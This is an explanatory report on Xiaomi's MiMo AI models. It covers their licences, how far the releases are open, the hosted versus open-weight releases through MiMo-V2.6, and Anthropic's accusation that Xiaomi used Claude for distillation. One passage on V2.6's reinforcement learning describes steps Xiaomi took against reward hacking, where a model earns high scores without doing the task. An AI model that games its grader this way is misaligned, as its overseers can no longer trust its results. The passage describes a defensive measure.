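# Xiaomi MiMo: open-weight licences, statements on openness and safety documentation

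## What open weights and licences mean, and the MiMo releases of 2025

MiMo is a family of AI models from Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones, home appliances and electric cars. Some models handle only text, while others also handle images, video or sound. The first came out in April 2025, and by September 2026 the line had reached MiMo-V2.6. Most are open-weight, which means anyone may download, run or change the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Xiaomi calls these releases open source. Whether that is accurate depends on what the company published with each model and on what terms. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has accused Xiaomi of using Claude to produce training data.

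Most of the 2025 models come from a group that signs its papers "LLM-Core Xiaomi". Gizmochina described the group as newly assembled when the first model appeared. Luo Fuli has led the MiMo team since November 2025. She previously worked at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where she was a key developer of DeepSeek-V2, according to TMTPost's *Luo Fuli Debuts Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash MoE Model at 2025 Ecosystem Partner Conference* (2025).

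### The parts of a release

A developer can publish some parts of a model and not others, and each part lets outsiders do different things. A user who has the finished model's weights and enough hardware can run the model without sending prompts to Xiaomi, train it further on new examples, and keep it if Xiaomi later changes its plans. A hosted API, which gives access to a model on the developer's own servers, offers much less, because the developer sets the terms of service and can change the price or replace the model.

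The base model is the model after pre-training, before anyone trains it to follow instructions and act as an agent. Researchers want it because they can try their own methods from the same starting point. For example, Xiaomi's model card for *MiMo-7B-RL-Zero* (the page that describes the model's design, tests and use) reports that the base model scored 32.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition used as a test. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well, raised the score to 56.4%. A version trained on worked examples before RL scored 68.2%. Xiaomi published every model in that comparison, so anyone can rerun it.

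Training code would show the exact procedure, including details that a paper leaves out, whereas inference code only runs a finished model. Training data would let outsiders look for copyrighted books, private information, or test questions included by accident. With the data, the code and a great deal of computing power, they could try to rebuild the model. A technical report describes the method, but readers cannot check its results unless the developer also releases the weights and an evaluation suite, which let others repeat the tests.

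### The MIT License and its alternatives

The MIT License is a software licence of fewer than 200 words. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the licensed work, free of charge. The only condition is that every copy or substantial portion must include the copyright notice and the text of the licence. The work comes "as is", without warranty of any kind, and its authors accept no liability.

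That disclaimer expressly includes non-infringement, so Xiaomi does not promise that a MiMo model is free of other people's rights. This matters more for an AI model than for most software. If a publisher or a rival company brought a claim against a business that built a product on the weights, the licence would give the business no recourse against Xiaomi.

The licence also doesn't restrict what the models are used for or how large a user can be, and it doesn't require users to publish their changes. A company may retrain a MiMo model, keep the result secret and sell it under its own name, provided the notice stays with it. When Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.5 in 2026, it likewise told developers that they could use the weights commercially, train them further and fine-tune them without asking permission. Ordinary law still applies, but the licence gives Xiaomi no way to stop a use it dislikes.

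Apache 2.0 is the other common permissive licence. Its main addition to the MIT licence, which does not mention patents, is an express patent licence from each contributor. That patent licence ends for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. Apache 2.0 also requires users to mark the files they have changed. Like the MIT licence, it disclaims any warranty of non-infringement. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025.

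Other developers write their own terms. Meta's Llama 4 Community License, from April 2025, requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to request a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. All users must also follow an acceptable use policy that prohibits military applications, among other things. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, rejects Meta's description of Llama as "open source" because of such limits on who may use the models and for what. The MIT licence has no such limits, so any objection to Xiaomi's use of "open source" has to concern what the company left out of the release.

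### MiMo-7B

Xiaomi released MiMo-7B, a text model with about 7 billion parameters (individual weights), on 30 April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *China AI rising* (2025). It published four checkpoints, or saved versions: the base model, a version fine-tuned on worked examples, and two trained with reinforcement learning. A fifth followed a month later, and Xiaomi's *MiMo* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face now holds all five. Xiaomi said in its technical report, *MiMo* (2025), that it released the models because they and the report would together help others develop strong reasoning models.

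The report describes Xiaomi's methods in detail but is vague about the data. The pre-training corpus contained about 25 trillion tokens (word fragments) from web pages, academic papers, books, code and synthetic text. Mathematics and code made up roughly 70% of the mixture in the second of three stages, and synthetic answers made up about 10% in the third. Xiaomi does not list the sites or books it used. "Advanced reasoning models" wrote the synthetic material, but the account of the pre-training data does not name them. The fine-tuning data included "proprietary distilled data", which suggests that Xiaomi used distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The report does not name the other model. Xiaomi also says it removed fine-tuning questions that shared a run of 16 words or word fragments with a benchmark, a sensible precaution that nobody outside the company can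 check without the data.

The licence caused some confusion at the start. Product Hunt's *MiMo* page announced an "Open-source (Apache 2.0) LLM series", while Hugging Face lists the models as MIT. Both labels have a basis, because Xiaomi used two repositories with different licences:

- The code is under Apache 2.0. The README for it, Xiaomi's *Unlocking the Reasoning Potential of Language Model*, applies that licence to "this code repository", and Ecosyste.ms' *MiMo* record, a catalogue entry for Xiaomi's own repository on GitHub, shows a licence file and the same licence.
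- The weights are under MIT. The card for Xiaomi's RL-Zero checkpoint applies MIT to "this model repository".

So the launch notice was wrong about the licence for the models themselves. The error did little harm because both licences allow commercial use, but a company that took the weights believing they came with Apache's patent licence did not have one. The code is modest. Its README explains how to run the models, with a small script for loading them into the inference program vLLM, but not how to train them.

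### MiMo-VL, MiMo-Audio and MiMo-Embodied

MiMo-VL-7B, which takes images and video as well as text, followed in mid-2025. Xiaomi published one checkpoint from before RL and one from after it, and later announced revised versions of both in its *MiMo VL 7B SFT 2508* card. The pre-RL checkpoint had already been fine-tuned, so this release had no separate base model. Xiaomi also released an evaluation suite of more than 50 tasks, with full prompts and protocols. *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives transparency and reproducibility as the reason for the suite, which is fair for the test results. Xiaomi did not release the training data, which includes a "proprietary" collection of school-level problems.

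Voxel51's *XiaomiMiMo/MiMo-VL-7B-RL* listing gives the licence as MIT. However, the component of the model that turns images into numbers started as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 vision encoder. A user who wants to know who holds all the rights has to look beyond Xiaomi's licence, which gives no warranty about this.

Xiaomi announced *MiMo-Audio* (2025) on 19 September 2025. It released a base model, an instruction-tuned model, its evaluation suite and SpeechMMLU, a test set of 8,549 general-knowledge questions in 34 subjects, converted to speech. The weights and code have different licences, as they did for MiMo-7B. The metadata of Xiaomi's *MiMo Audio* model page lists MIT for the weights, and the entry *MiMo-Audio* (2025) in a third-party software directory lists Apache 2.0 for the code.

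The technical report *MiMo-Audio* (2025) presents Xiaomi's work as the first "comprehensive and replicable blueprint" for training models that generate speech. This is the closest Xiaomi comes to stating a reason for the release, but the claim is overstated. The central finding is that new abilities appeared once training was scaled up to more than 100 million hours of audio, and Xiaomi describes that audio only by type: public podcasts, audiobooks, news broadcasts, interviews and conference recordings. Another laboratory could copy the design, but it would have to find its own recordings on that scale, and it could not tell whether a different result came from the method or the recordings.

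Given 16 paired examples in its prompt, the MiMo-Audio base model can convert a sentence spoken by one person into another person's voice. Xiaomi's licence has no use restrictions, so the same terms apply to a dubbing studio and a telephone fraudster. Criminal law, rather than the licence, prohibits the fraud.

MiMo-Embodied, from November 2025, is a model for robots and self-driving cars that Xiaomi's Embodied Intelligence Team built on MiMo-VL. The team published the code and weights, and wrote in *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) that it was describing the design and training in detail to help further research. The files for Xiaomi's *MiMo-Embodied-7B* are tagged MIT and include a 1.18-kilobyte licence file, which has room for little beyond the standard MIT text.

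This release is the most open of the five about its training data. The report names ten datasets for the robotics part alone, including PixMo-Points for locating objects in pictures and RoboVQA for questions about long sequences of actions, and explains what each was for. Readers can look up most of them. But the disclosure is partial, because the general training data is the undisclosed MiMo-VL corpus and the team added some 3D data of its own.

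### MiMo-V2-Flash

The last release of the year, MiMo-V2-Flash, was much larger. It has 309 billion parameters but uses only 15 billion for any one token, a mixture-of-experts design that keeps running costs down. Xiaomi announced it on 16 December 2025, and Luo presented it at a company conference the next day. The release included the finished model, the base model, and three small extra layers that draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check. In Xiaomi's tests, those layers made text generation up to 2.6 times faster. Publishing them helped anyone who runs the model, and the release would still have counted as "open weights" without them.

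Xiaomi announced MiMo-V2-Flash with both the weights and the inference code under the MIT licence, whereas the earlier models had split licensing. It also contributed the inference code to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and LMSYS's *SGLang Day-0 Support for MiMo-V2-Flash Model* (2025) describes how SGLang runs the new design efficiently. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the purpose as "to foster open research and community collaboration". Xiaomi presumably had a commercial purpose as well, since its announcement also offered a hosted API, free for a limited time and then at $0.10 per million input tokens.

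Xiaomi made a broader claim in its launch post: "As usual, we are open-sourcing everything." That claim can be checked against the independent European Open Source AI Index, which has support from the Dutch Research Council and assesses each release item by item. Its *MiMo* entry was last updated on 13 March 2026.

| Item | What the index found for MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|
| Base model weights | Available on Hugging Face |
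| Final model weights | Available on Hugging Face |
| Licence | MIT, which the OSI approves |
| Base model data | Described only at a high level |
| Final model data | Described only at a high level |
| Training code | None; the repository only has information on the report |
| Code documentation | None, as there is no code |
| Hardware architecture | Outlined in the report |
| Preprint | Published |
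| Peer-reviewed paper | None found |
| Model card | High-level information |
| Datasheet | None found |

A datasheet is a structured record of where a dataset came from, who collected it and how. The entry is slightly unfair to Xiaomi, since "no code" leaves out the inference code that went to SGLang. But the release did omit much of what was used to train the model. It did not include the 27-trillion-token pre-training corpus described in Xiaomi's own report, the roughly 120,000 coding tasks and 150,000 search tasks used for RL, or the specialist "teacher" models whose skills the final model absorbed.

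"Everything" is therefore wrong on any reading. "Open source" is harder to judge, because people use it in two ways. Many developers apply it to any model with downloadable weights and a permissive licence, and MiMo-V2-Flash easily qualifies. The OSI's Open Source AI Definition, from October 2024, is stricter and requires the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, so a company with legal worries about its corpus could still comply. MiMo-V2-Flash meets the requirement on weights and part of the one on code. It fails the one on data, because the pre-training report's description of the data is hardly more specific than "public web content, books, academic papers".

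The stricter definition matters little to a business that wants a cheap model to build on, because the business can do almost anything with the weights. The missing parts matter to people who want to know how the model was made, such as a researcher who suspects that test questions leaked into training, or an author checking whether her books were used. For them, MiMo-V2-Flash is an open-weight model with a good technical report. Xiaomi could have told them more, since its robotics team had named its datasets a month earlier.

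## The closed MiMo-V2-Pro and the open MiMo-V2.5, March to August 2026

Xiaomi published weights with each of its 2025 MiMo releases but stopped in March 2026, when it released its strongest model so far. Xiaomi's *Model Release* (2026), a log of its hosted models, dates three new ones to 18 March: MiMo-V2-Pro, MiMo-V2-Omni (which also handles images and sound) and the speech generator MiMo-V2-TTS. Developers could use them on Xiaomi's servers but not download them.

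V2-Pro has just over a trillion parameters, about three times as many as V2-Flash, and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Xiaomi built it to run agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps by running commands, searching and editing files. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is a million tokens. V2-Pro, the best MiMo model that Xiaomi sold, was now well ahead of V2-Flash, the best one that anyone could download. The technology site VentureBeat reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave V2-Pro 49 points on its index of general ability and V2-Flash 41.

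### Hunter Alpha

V2-Pro had already been in public use for a week under the name Hunter Alpha. It appeared on 11 March as a free model with no named developer on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Its advertised size and context window matched what Chinese media expected of DeepSeek's next model, V4, and many people guessed that DeepSeek was secretly testing it. According to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, Reuters questioned the chatbot, and its answers described "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" but did not name its developer.

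Xiaomi ended the speculation on 18 March by announcing that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of V2-Pro. Its shares rose by as much as 5.8% on the news, according to Reuters' *Mystery AI Model Was Xiaomi's, Not DeepSeek's* (2026). V2-Omni seems to have had a similar trial. Zuo identified it as Healer Alpha, another anonymous model, in the Product Hunt post *MiMo-V2-Pro & Omni*.

Anonymous trials are fairly common. The Chinese company Zhipu AI had tested part of its GLM-5 system on OpenRouter in February under the name Pony Alpha. Such trials let a developer collect opinions that are not influenced by its brand, but they require a lot of trust from users. OpenRouter warned on its *Hunter Alpha* (2026) page that the provider logged all prompts and completions and might use them to improve the model. Usage passed a trillion tokens, much of it from coding tools, so people were presumably sending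 their own code to a provider that they knew was logging it but could not identify.

After the announcement, Xiaomi offered another week of free access through five agent programs: OpenClaw, OpenCode, KiloCode, Blackbox and Cline. Anthropic later alleged that the free trial of V2-Pro was used for distillation. The normal price was $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and twice that for requests longer than 256,000 tokens. Xiaomi advertised this as one-fifth the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. This was roughly accurate for short requests, although the input price was a third of Sonnet's. On the longest requests, the saving over Sonnet shrank to a third on input and 60% on output.

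### Luo's promise and what became of it

Luo Fuli addressed the missing weights at once. In a post on X, which The Standard's report dates to Thursday 19 March, she called the launch "a quiet ambush". VentureBeat quoted her as saying that Xiaomi would open-source a variant of the new release "when the models are stable enough to deserve it". heise's *Xiaomi's new AI model* also reported her saying that an open release might follow if the models became stable enough. She gave no date and did not say how stability would be judged.

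This condition has some justification, although suspicion is reasonable because the model was apparently stable enough to sell. A company can repair a hosted model overnight but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Xiaomi had recently repaired V2-Flash in this way, updating the hosted version under the same name in January and again in February. It reported that the share of successful tool calls (requests to outside programs) rose from 44% to 64% and then to 97%.

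Xiaomi's later figures also suggest that V2-Pro had a serious weakness with very long prompts. The *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* model card includes results from GraphWalks, a test that fills the prompt with a large network of linked points and asks the model to trace the links. V2-Pro's scores fell quickly beyond 128,000 tokens and reached 0.00 at a million on both parts of the test. Its successor scored 0.37 and 0.62 at that length. The results give Luo's explanation some support, although this is one demanding test and Xiaomi had an interest in making the new model look better than the old one. They also count against the sales pitch, because customers had been paying double for the range in which the model did worst.

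There is no sign that Xiaomi ever published the V2-Pro weights. The models featured on Xiaomi's Hugging Face page in June 2026 included the V2.5 models and their base models, but not V2-Pro or V2-Omni. Whether Luo kept her promise depends on what counts as a variant. Xiaomi calls V2-Pro the predecessor of V2.5-Pro, and the two are about the same size, so developers who wanted an open model of that class got a better one within six weeks, but researchers still could not examine the model people had used in March. VentureBeat had pointed out at launch that, without the weights, a company's security team could not inspect V2-Pro itself before trusting it with sensitive work, and the V2.5 release did not change this.

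### The V2.5 release

Xiaomi put MiMo-V2.5-Pro and MiMo-V2.5 on its platform as a public beta on 23 April and released the weights of both under the MIT License on 28 April. V2.5-Pro is a text model with 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. V2.5 has 310 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, and takes images, video and audio as well as text. The Standard reported that Xiaomi trained the larger model on 27 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 48 trillion.

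The release included both base models, and the licence permits commercial use and further training without Xiaomi's approval. Including the base models was generous, because few people besides researchers want them. In June, Xiaomi's Hugging Face page showed about 66,000 downloads for V2.5-Pro and 464 for its base model, and about 149,000 for V2.5 and 313 for its base model.

Xiaomi again described the release too broadly. Its page for V2.5-Pro calls the model "fully open-sourced" and says this covers the weights, the model card and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The list leaves out training data and training code, the same gap as with V2-Flash, so V2.5-Pro is also an open-weight model.

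Xiaomi announced four speech models together but published weights and code for only one, V2.5-ASR, which turns speech into text. It offered the other three, which generate speech, only on its own platform, free for a limited time. One has a set of ready-made voices, another creates a voice from a written description, and the third copies a real person's voice from a few seconds of recording. Xiaomi also released a small open-source add-on that lets agents call these models, but it requires the hosted service.

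The announcement does not explain the split. Commercial value seems at least as likely a reason as fear of fraud, since Xiaomi pitched the voices at makers of games, audio dramas and advertising. Fear of fraud would be a good reason to keep a voice-copying model on servers where Xiaomi can monitor its use and cut people off. But it would not explain keeping the model with ready-made voices there too, and Xiaomi had published MiMo-Audio, which can also imitate a speaker, seven months earlier.

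Like the earlier small models, V2.5-ASR has different licences for its weights and code. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-ASR* card lists MIT for the weights, and SourceForge's *MiMo-V2.5-ASR* entry, a mirror of the code, lists Apache 2.0. V2.5-ASR was the only model that outsiders could download before Xiaomi sold access to it.

| Model | On Xiaomi's hosted API | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| V2-Pro | 18 March 2026 | None found |
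| V2-Omni | 18 March 2026 | None found |
| V2-TTS | 18 March 2026 | None found |
| V2.5-Pro | 23 April 2026 | 28 April, MIT, with base model |
| V2.5 | 23 April 2026 | 28 April, MIT, with base model |
| V2.5-TTS (three models) | 23 April 2026 | None found |
| V2.5-ASR | 2 June 2026 | April, MIT |

### Xiaomi's case for openness

Xiaomi gave its fullest explanation of why it opens models in the 28 April announcement. It wrote that the value of open source lies partly in disclosing weights but "more importantly, in the co-construction of the ecosystem", by which it meant getting other companies to build chips, software and products that work with MiMo. It also credited community feedback with every step of the models' growth.

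Chip makers' support for V2.5-Pro is the best evidence for this claim. Xiaomi named seven companies, five of them Chinese, that had the model running on their hardware on the first day: Alibaba's T-Head, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Baidu's Kunlun, Enflame, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. Adapting a model to a new chip means running it on that chip, so the manufacturer needs the weights. Xiaomi could have shared them privately, but publishing them also lets every customer of those manufacturers use the adapted model. SGLang and vLLM also supported the model on the first day.

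The feedback argument is weaker, because someone who downloads the weights can run them for years without telling Xiaomi anything. Hosted models give developers far more information. The clearest example of users helping to improve a MiMo model comes from the closed V2-Pro. During its trial as Hunter Alpha, the provider logged every prompt, and Xiaomi said that a week of work in that period had improved the model's handling of long texts and its stability in agents.

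Xiaomi launched the MiMo Orbit programme alongside the weights. Its larger part offered developers 100 trillion free tokens from 28 April to 28 May, about a hundred times the number Xiaomi had reported for Hunter Alpha's trial. Developers had to apply, and Xiaomi based each award on what they planned to do. The largest award was a subscription worth 659 yuan. The other part gave temporary free access to users of selected agent programs. Orbit promoted Xiaomi's hosted API and would have worked in much the same way if the weights had stayed private.

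Luo's other public remarks from that time are mostly about speed. In a podcast interview that The Standard reported alongside the release, she described a team of 100 people with almost no hierarchy. She had set each of them a target of at least 100 exchanges a day with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and said the team now produced in three or four weeks what used to take about 40 weeks. She also predicted artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, within two years. A team leader who expects that has a strong reason to ask which weights she might later want to take back, but the April announcement does not address this.

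### MiMo Code

In June Xiaomi extended its open releases from models to the tools that use them with MiMo Code, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. Sina's *小米推出 AI 编程助手 MiMo Code 并开源* (2026) reported the release of version 0.1.0 on 12 June. Xiaomi built it on OpenCode, an existing open-source assistant, added memory that lasts between sessions, and published the result under the MIT License.

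"Open source" describes MiMo Code better than it describes the models, because a programmer who has the program's source code can read, change and rebuild it without needing any hidden training data. But the licence covers only the program. MiMo Code came with free use of MiMo-V2.5 for a limited time, and that model ran on Xiaomi's servers. Users could connect DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM models instead, though Xiaomi made its own model the easiest to start with.

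### Ecosystem or sales

The obvious commercial explanation is that releasing the weights for free advertises a paid service. This is plausible because V2.5-Pro is so large. Its weights take up about a terabyte, and the sample set-up on Xiaomi's model card spreads them over 16 processors. Very few developers own that much hardware, so most who want to try the open model will pay someone to run it.

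Under the MIT License, however, any cloud company can sell access to V2.5-Pro and undercut Xiaomi's price without paying Xiaomi anything. Xiaomi helped Amazon, one of the largest cloud companies, get the model running on the first day. If Xiaomi's main aim had been income from the API, it would have made more sense to keep V2.5-Pro closed, as it had done with V2-Pro, or to write a licence that barred rival hosts. Instead, it gave up its exclusive position after five days.

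Xiaomi's device business offers another explanation. DIGITIMES's *Xiaomi unveils MiMo-V2-Flash open-source model to enhance human-car-home ecosystem* reported that Luo had presented V2-Flash in December 2025 as a foundation for the company's connected products. This is a good reason for Xiaomi to build models, but not to open them, since a car or a phone can use a closed model just as well. Openness helps the device business only indirectly, for example when chip makers and programmers improve software that Xiaomi also uses. Xiaomi does seem to see some benefit in openness beyond the MiMo team, since it also open-sourced a robotics model on 5 August, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

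Xiaomi's need for adoption best explains why it gave away weights, tokens and a coding tool. The phone maker had entered the field only a year earlier and needed developers to try its models and build on them. This is close to what Xiaomi says about building an ecosystem, so its stated and commercial motives are largely the same. It also means that Xiaomi's openness depends on how useful it is to the company. In March, Luo made stability the condition for releasing weights, and the April announcement does not commit Xiaomi to publishing the next model.

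## MiMo-V2.6 and Anthropic's distillation charge, September 2026 onward

Xiaomi published the weights of its next model, MiMo-V2.6, on 21 September 2026, with a technical report, reinforcement learning software and thousands of training tasks. The release included parts of the training process that Xiaomi had previously kept back. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had accused Xiaomi of feeding Xiaomi users' conversations into Claude to make training data. If that is true, Xiaomi has been open about its methods but has not disclosed where some of its training data came from.

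### The livestreamed training runs

Xiaomi began disclosing details before the models were finished. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (18 September 2026), a public dashboard showed the reinforcement learning (RL) of two unreleased models, V2.6-Pro and V2.6-Flash. It displayed the scores and number of the models' attempts, the time per step and the computing cost so far, all taken directly from the training logs. It also showed test results from partway through training. Luo Fuli said the team had spent nearly six months after V2.5 studying how far RL could scale.

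A developer that publishes such figures only after its runs finish can quietly omit one that went badly. Xiaomi gave up some of that control, although it still chose which runs to show, and viewers had to trust its logs. The runs were still going when TechNode reported on them, and anyone could download the finished models three days later, so nobody had much time to test them before their release became irreversible.

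### What Xiaomi released

V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters and V2.6-Flash has 309 billion, almost the same sizes as the two V2.5 models. Both accept text, images, video and audio, whereas V2.5-Pro handled only text. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reported that V2.6-Pro was under the MIT License and that its score of 46 on Artificial Analysis's index was the highest of any open-weight model. The best closed models scored higher, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and GPT-6 Astra at 52.8, according to ifeng's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026). Xiaomi made its strongest model available to download on the day it was announced, whereas in March it had kept its strongest model closed.

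Most of the new information is about RL. Leiphone's *深度拆解 MiMo-V2.6* explains that Xiaomi mixed coding, general agent work, vision and cybersecurity into a single run. Each training step used 1,568 prompts, and the model made 16 attempts at each one. Xiaomi says that 30 steps produced about 750,000 trajectories, which are complete records of an attempt, including every command and its result. The arithmetic is correct:

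- 1,568 prompts × 16 attempts = 25,088 trajectories per step
- 25,088 trajectories × 30 steps = 752,640 trajectories

Xiaomi's figures for trajectory length are also consistent. Franzen cites 2.7 to 3.7 billion training tokens per step from the technical report. Dividing by 25,088 trajectories per step gives about 108,000 to 147,000 tokens per trajectory, close to the 110,000 to 150,000 that Xiaomi states. This agreement does not prove that the run happened as Xiaomi describes.

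TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reported that Xiaomi put the cost of the runs at $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash, and that they took less than six days. That is about $3.48 per trajectory for Pro and $1.13 for Flash. For Pro, 43.5% of the money went on updating the model, 43.8% on generating the attempts and 12.7% on grading them. These shares add up to 100%, so the $2.62 million covers only one stage of training and excludes pre-training, salaries and the months of experiments beforehand. Building V2.6-Pro from scratch would cost far more.

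Leiphone describes the grading in enough detail to be useful to other laboratories. A coding task normally produces only a pass or a fail, so a tidy repair gets the same score as a clumsy one that works. Xiaomi's grader compares attempts at the same task, writes scoring criteria based on how they differ, and combines its judgement with the test result. Among successful attempts, the better ones get more weight in training. Xiaomi also made the task environments harder to exploit and cross-checked the graders to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

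Luo wrote about the run in an essay on X, *The Hard Road to Scaling Up RL*. According to ifeng, she said it was probably the largest single RL run in open source so far, and that its research and engineering were harder than those behind DeepSeek's R1, the 2025 model that made RL for reasoning famous. The first claim is plausible but hard to check, since few developers publish comparable figures. The second is a matter of opinion, although Luo used to work at DeepSeek.

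### The RL software and tasks

Xiaomi also released the RL framework, the software that runs this kind of training, and about 7,000 tasks with automatic graders, according to ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026), a summary of an article in The Decoder. The tasks cover fields including software development and cybersecurity. V2-Flash had come without training code or any of its RL tasks. Other researchers can now train their own models on some of Xiaomi's tasks and see whether the method works for them.

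The public tasks are probably not the full set. The run had thirty steps of 1,568 prompts each, enough for 47,040 different tasks, so Xiaomi would have had to use each public task six or seven times to fill it.

The MIT licence on the models does not automatically cover the framework or the tasks. Xiaomi tends to license components separately, so anyone who wants to reuse the tasks commercially should look for the tasks' own licence.

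### What was missing at launch

On launch day, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face held three models: the finished Pro, the finished Flash and the small MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B. It had no base model, although Xiaomi had included the base models with V2.5. The omission matters more than usual because the main claim about V2.6 is how much RL improved it. Measuring that requires the model as it was just before RL, which Xiaomi had provided for MiMo-7B. The text-only V2.5-Pro base is at best a rough substitute.

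The collection also omitted V2.6-Pro-UltraSpeed, which Xiaomi says generates text up to 20 times faster than the normal Pro. UltraSpeed may not be a separate model, since better hardware and software can make the same weights run faster. As with the earlier models, Xiaomi did not release the pre-training data.

The small model's name indicates that Xiaomi trained a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on outputs from V2.6. It is not improper for a company to distill its own model, and a model of this size is useful to people who cannot run one with a trillion parameters. But users need to check the terms of the original Qwen model as well as Xiaomi's. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of distillation, and says that Claude's outputs went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If Xiaomi started from one of those versions, the small model could have inherited material from Claude even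 if Xiaomi had never used Claude itself.

### Anthropic's charge

Anthropic made its accusation on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies and labels Xiaomi's campaign GTG-16008. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate training method and reserves the word "illicit" for large, covert campaigns that copy a model's abilities without permission. It does not offer Claude in China, so Xiaomi could not simply have bought access as an American company might.

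Anthropic says Xiaomi saved MiMo users' full requests and the models' responses, then replayed those sessions through Claude. Many of the sessions came from the agent programs OpenClaw and OpenCode. Claude turned long conversations into cleaner examples, reconstructed the software environments developers had been using, wrote both sides of simulated conversations and judged the quality of some answers. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi wanted the results for supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked examples, and for reinforcement learning.

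Anthropic counted more than 400,000 exchanges through more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days in March and April. That is about 20,000 a day, a small number beside those it gives for the other companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
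| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's busiest day had nearly 3 million exchanges, about seven times Xiaomi's total. A small campaign can still matter, because a few hundred thousand well-chosen examples are a lot of fine-tuning data. Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

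The charge against Xiaomi is narrower in another respect. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. It says its investigation "did not indicate" that Xiaomi did this. MiMo users apparently got answers from MiMo, and Xiaomi sent copies of their sessions to Claude separately.

### What Anthropic saw and what it infers

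Anthropic could see the requests that reached its servers, including their contents, their dates and the accounts that sent them. It says the contents included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi users in at least a dozen languages. This part of the charge rests on direct records, but Anthropic has published only totals and descriptions, so outsiders cannot inspect the records.

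Linking the traffic to Xiaomi took more interpretation. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to specific companies "with high confidence", but the requests came through proxy services, which pass on traffic for many customers. Some accounts that it tied to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared account cannot identify a company by itself. The contents of the requests are better evidence, because a large collection of saved MiMo sessions most likely came from Xiaomi or from a routing service that had kept copies. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, since Xiaomi sells a much cheaper rival to Claude. But Anthropic also volunteered that it had no sign of Xiaomi engaging in the worse conduct it alleges against Moonshot and DeepSeek, which it would probably not have done if it wanted only to damage Xiaomi.

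Anthropic says that Xiaomi used Claude to improve training data for "future models", but it names no released MiMo model that resulted, whereas it does name the Qwen versions in Alibaba's case. V2.6 was not yet out, but V2.5 had been available for months. Some headlines nevertheless tied the charge to V2.6. Goodtech's *Xiaomi publie MiMo-V2.6 en open source sur fond de plagiat de Claude* (2026) referred to plagiarism of Claude, and the headline that ClawBeat carried reported Anthropic as saying Claude "helped get it there". Given the timing, the data could have gone into V2.5, V2.6 or both, but Anthropic's report does not establish any of these.

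The weakest part of the charge concerns the free trial of V2-Pro. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi "may have" offered and extended the trial to collect sessions from developers abroad for distillation. Its evidence is that most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Xiaomi ran the trial partly through OpenClaw and OpenCode, which fits the sessions Anthropic describes. However, a company that ran a trial only to win customers would also have many sessions by the end, and could decide only then to use them. Free trials are also common, so the timing is weak evidence of why Xiaomi offered this one.

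### The Chinese government's response

China's commerce ministry rejected similar accusations from the US government, saying that American officials' claims of "industrial-scale" distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The ministry's response was about Chinese companies in general and did not address the 400,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi.

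According to another Caixin headline, from 9 September, US intelligence agencies and the FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation. Anthropic accuses seven, so the agencies must have left out at least one of them. Their accusation therefore cannot be counted as independent confirmation of all seven of Anthropic's cases.

The ministry's legal point is separate from its factual one. Using Claude through false accounts would break Anthropic's terms, but whether training on a model's answers violates anyone's property rights is a harder question. Many people in China might care more about the claim highlighted in Caixin's headline, that Chinese companies had passed Chinese users' data to an American one.

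### What the charge would mean for openness

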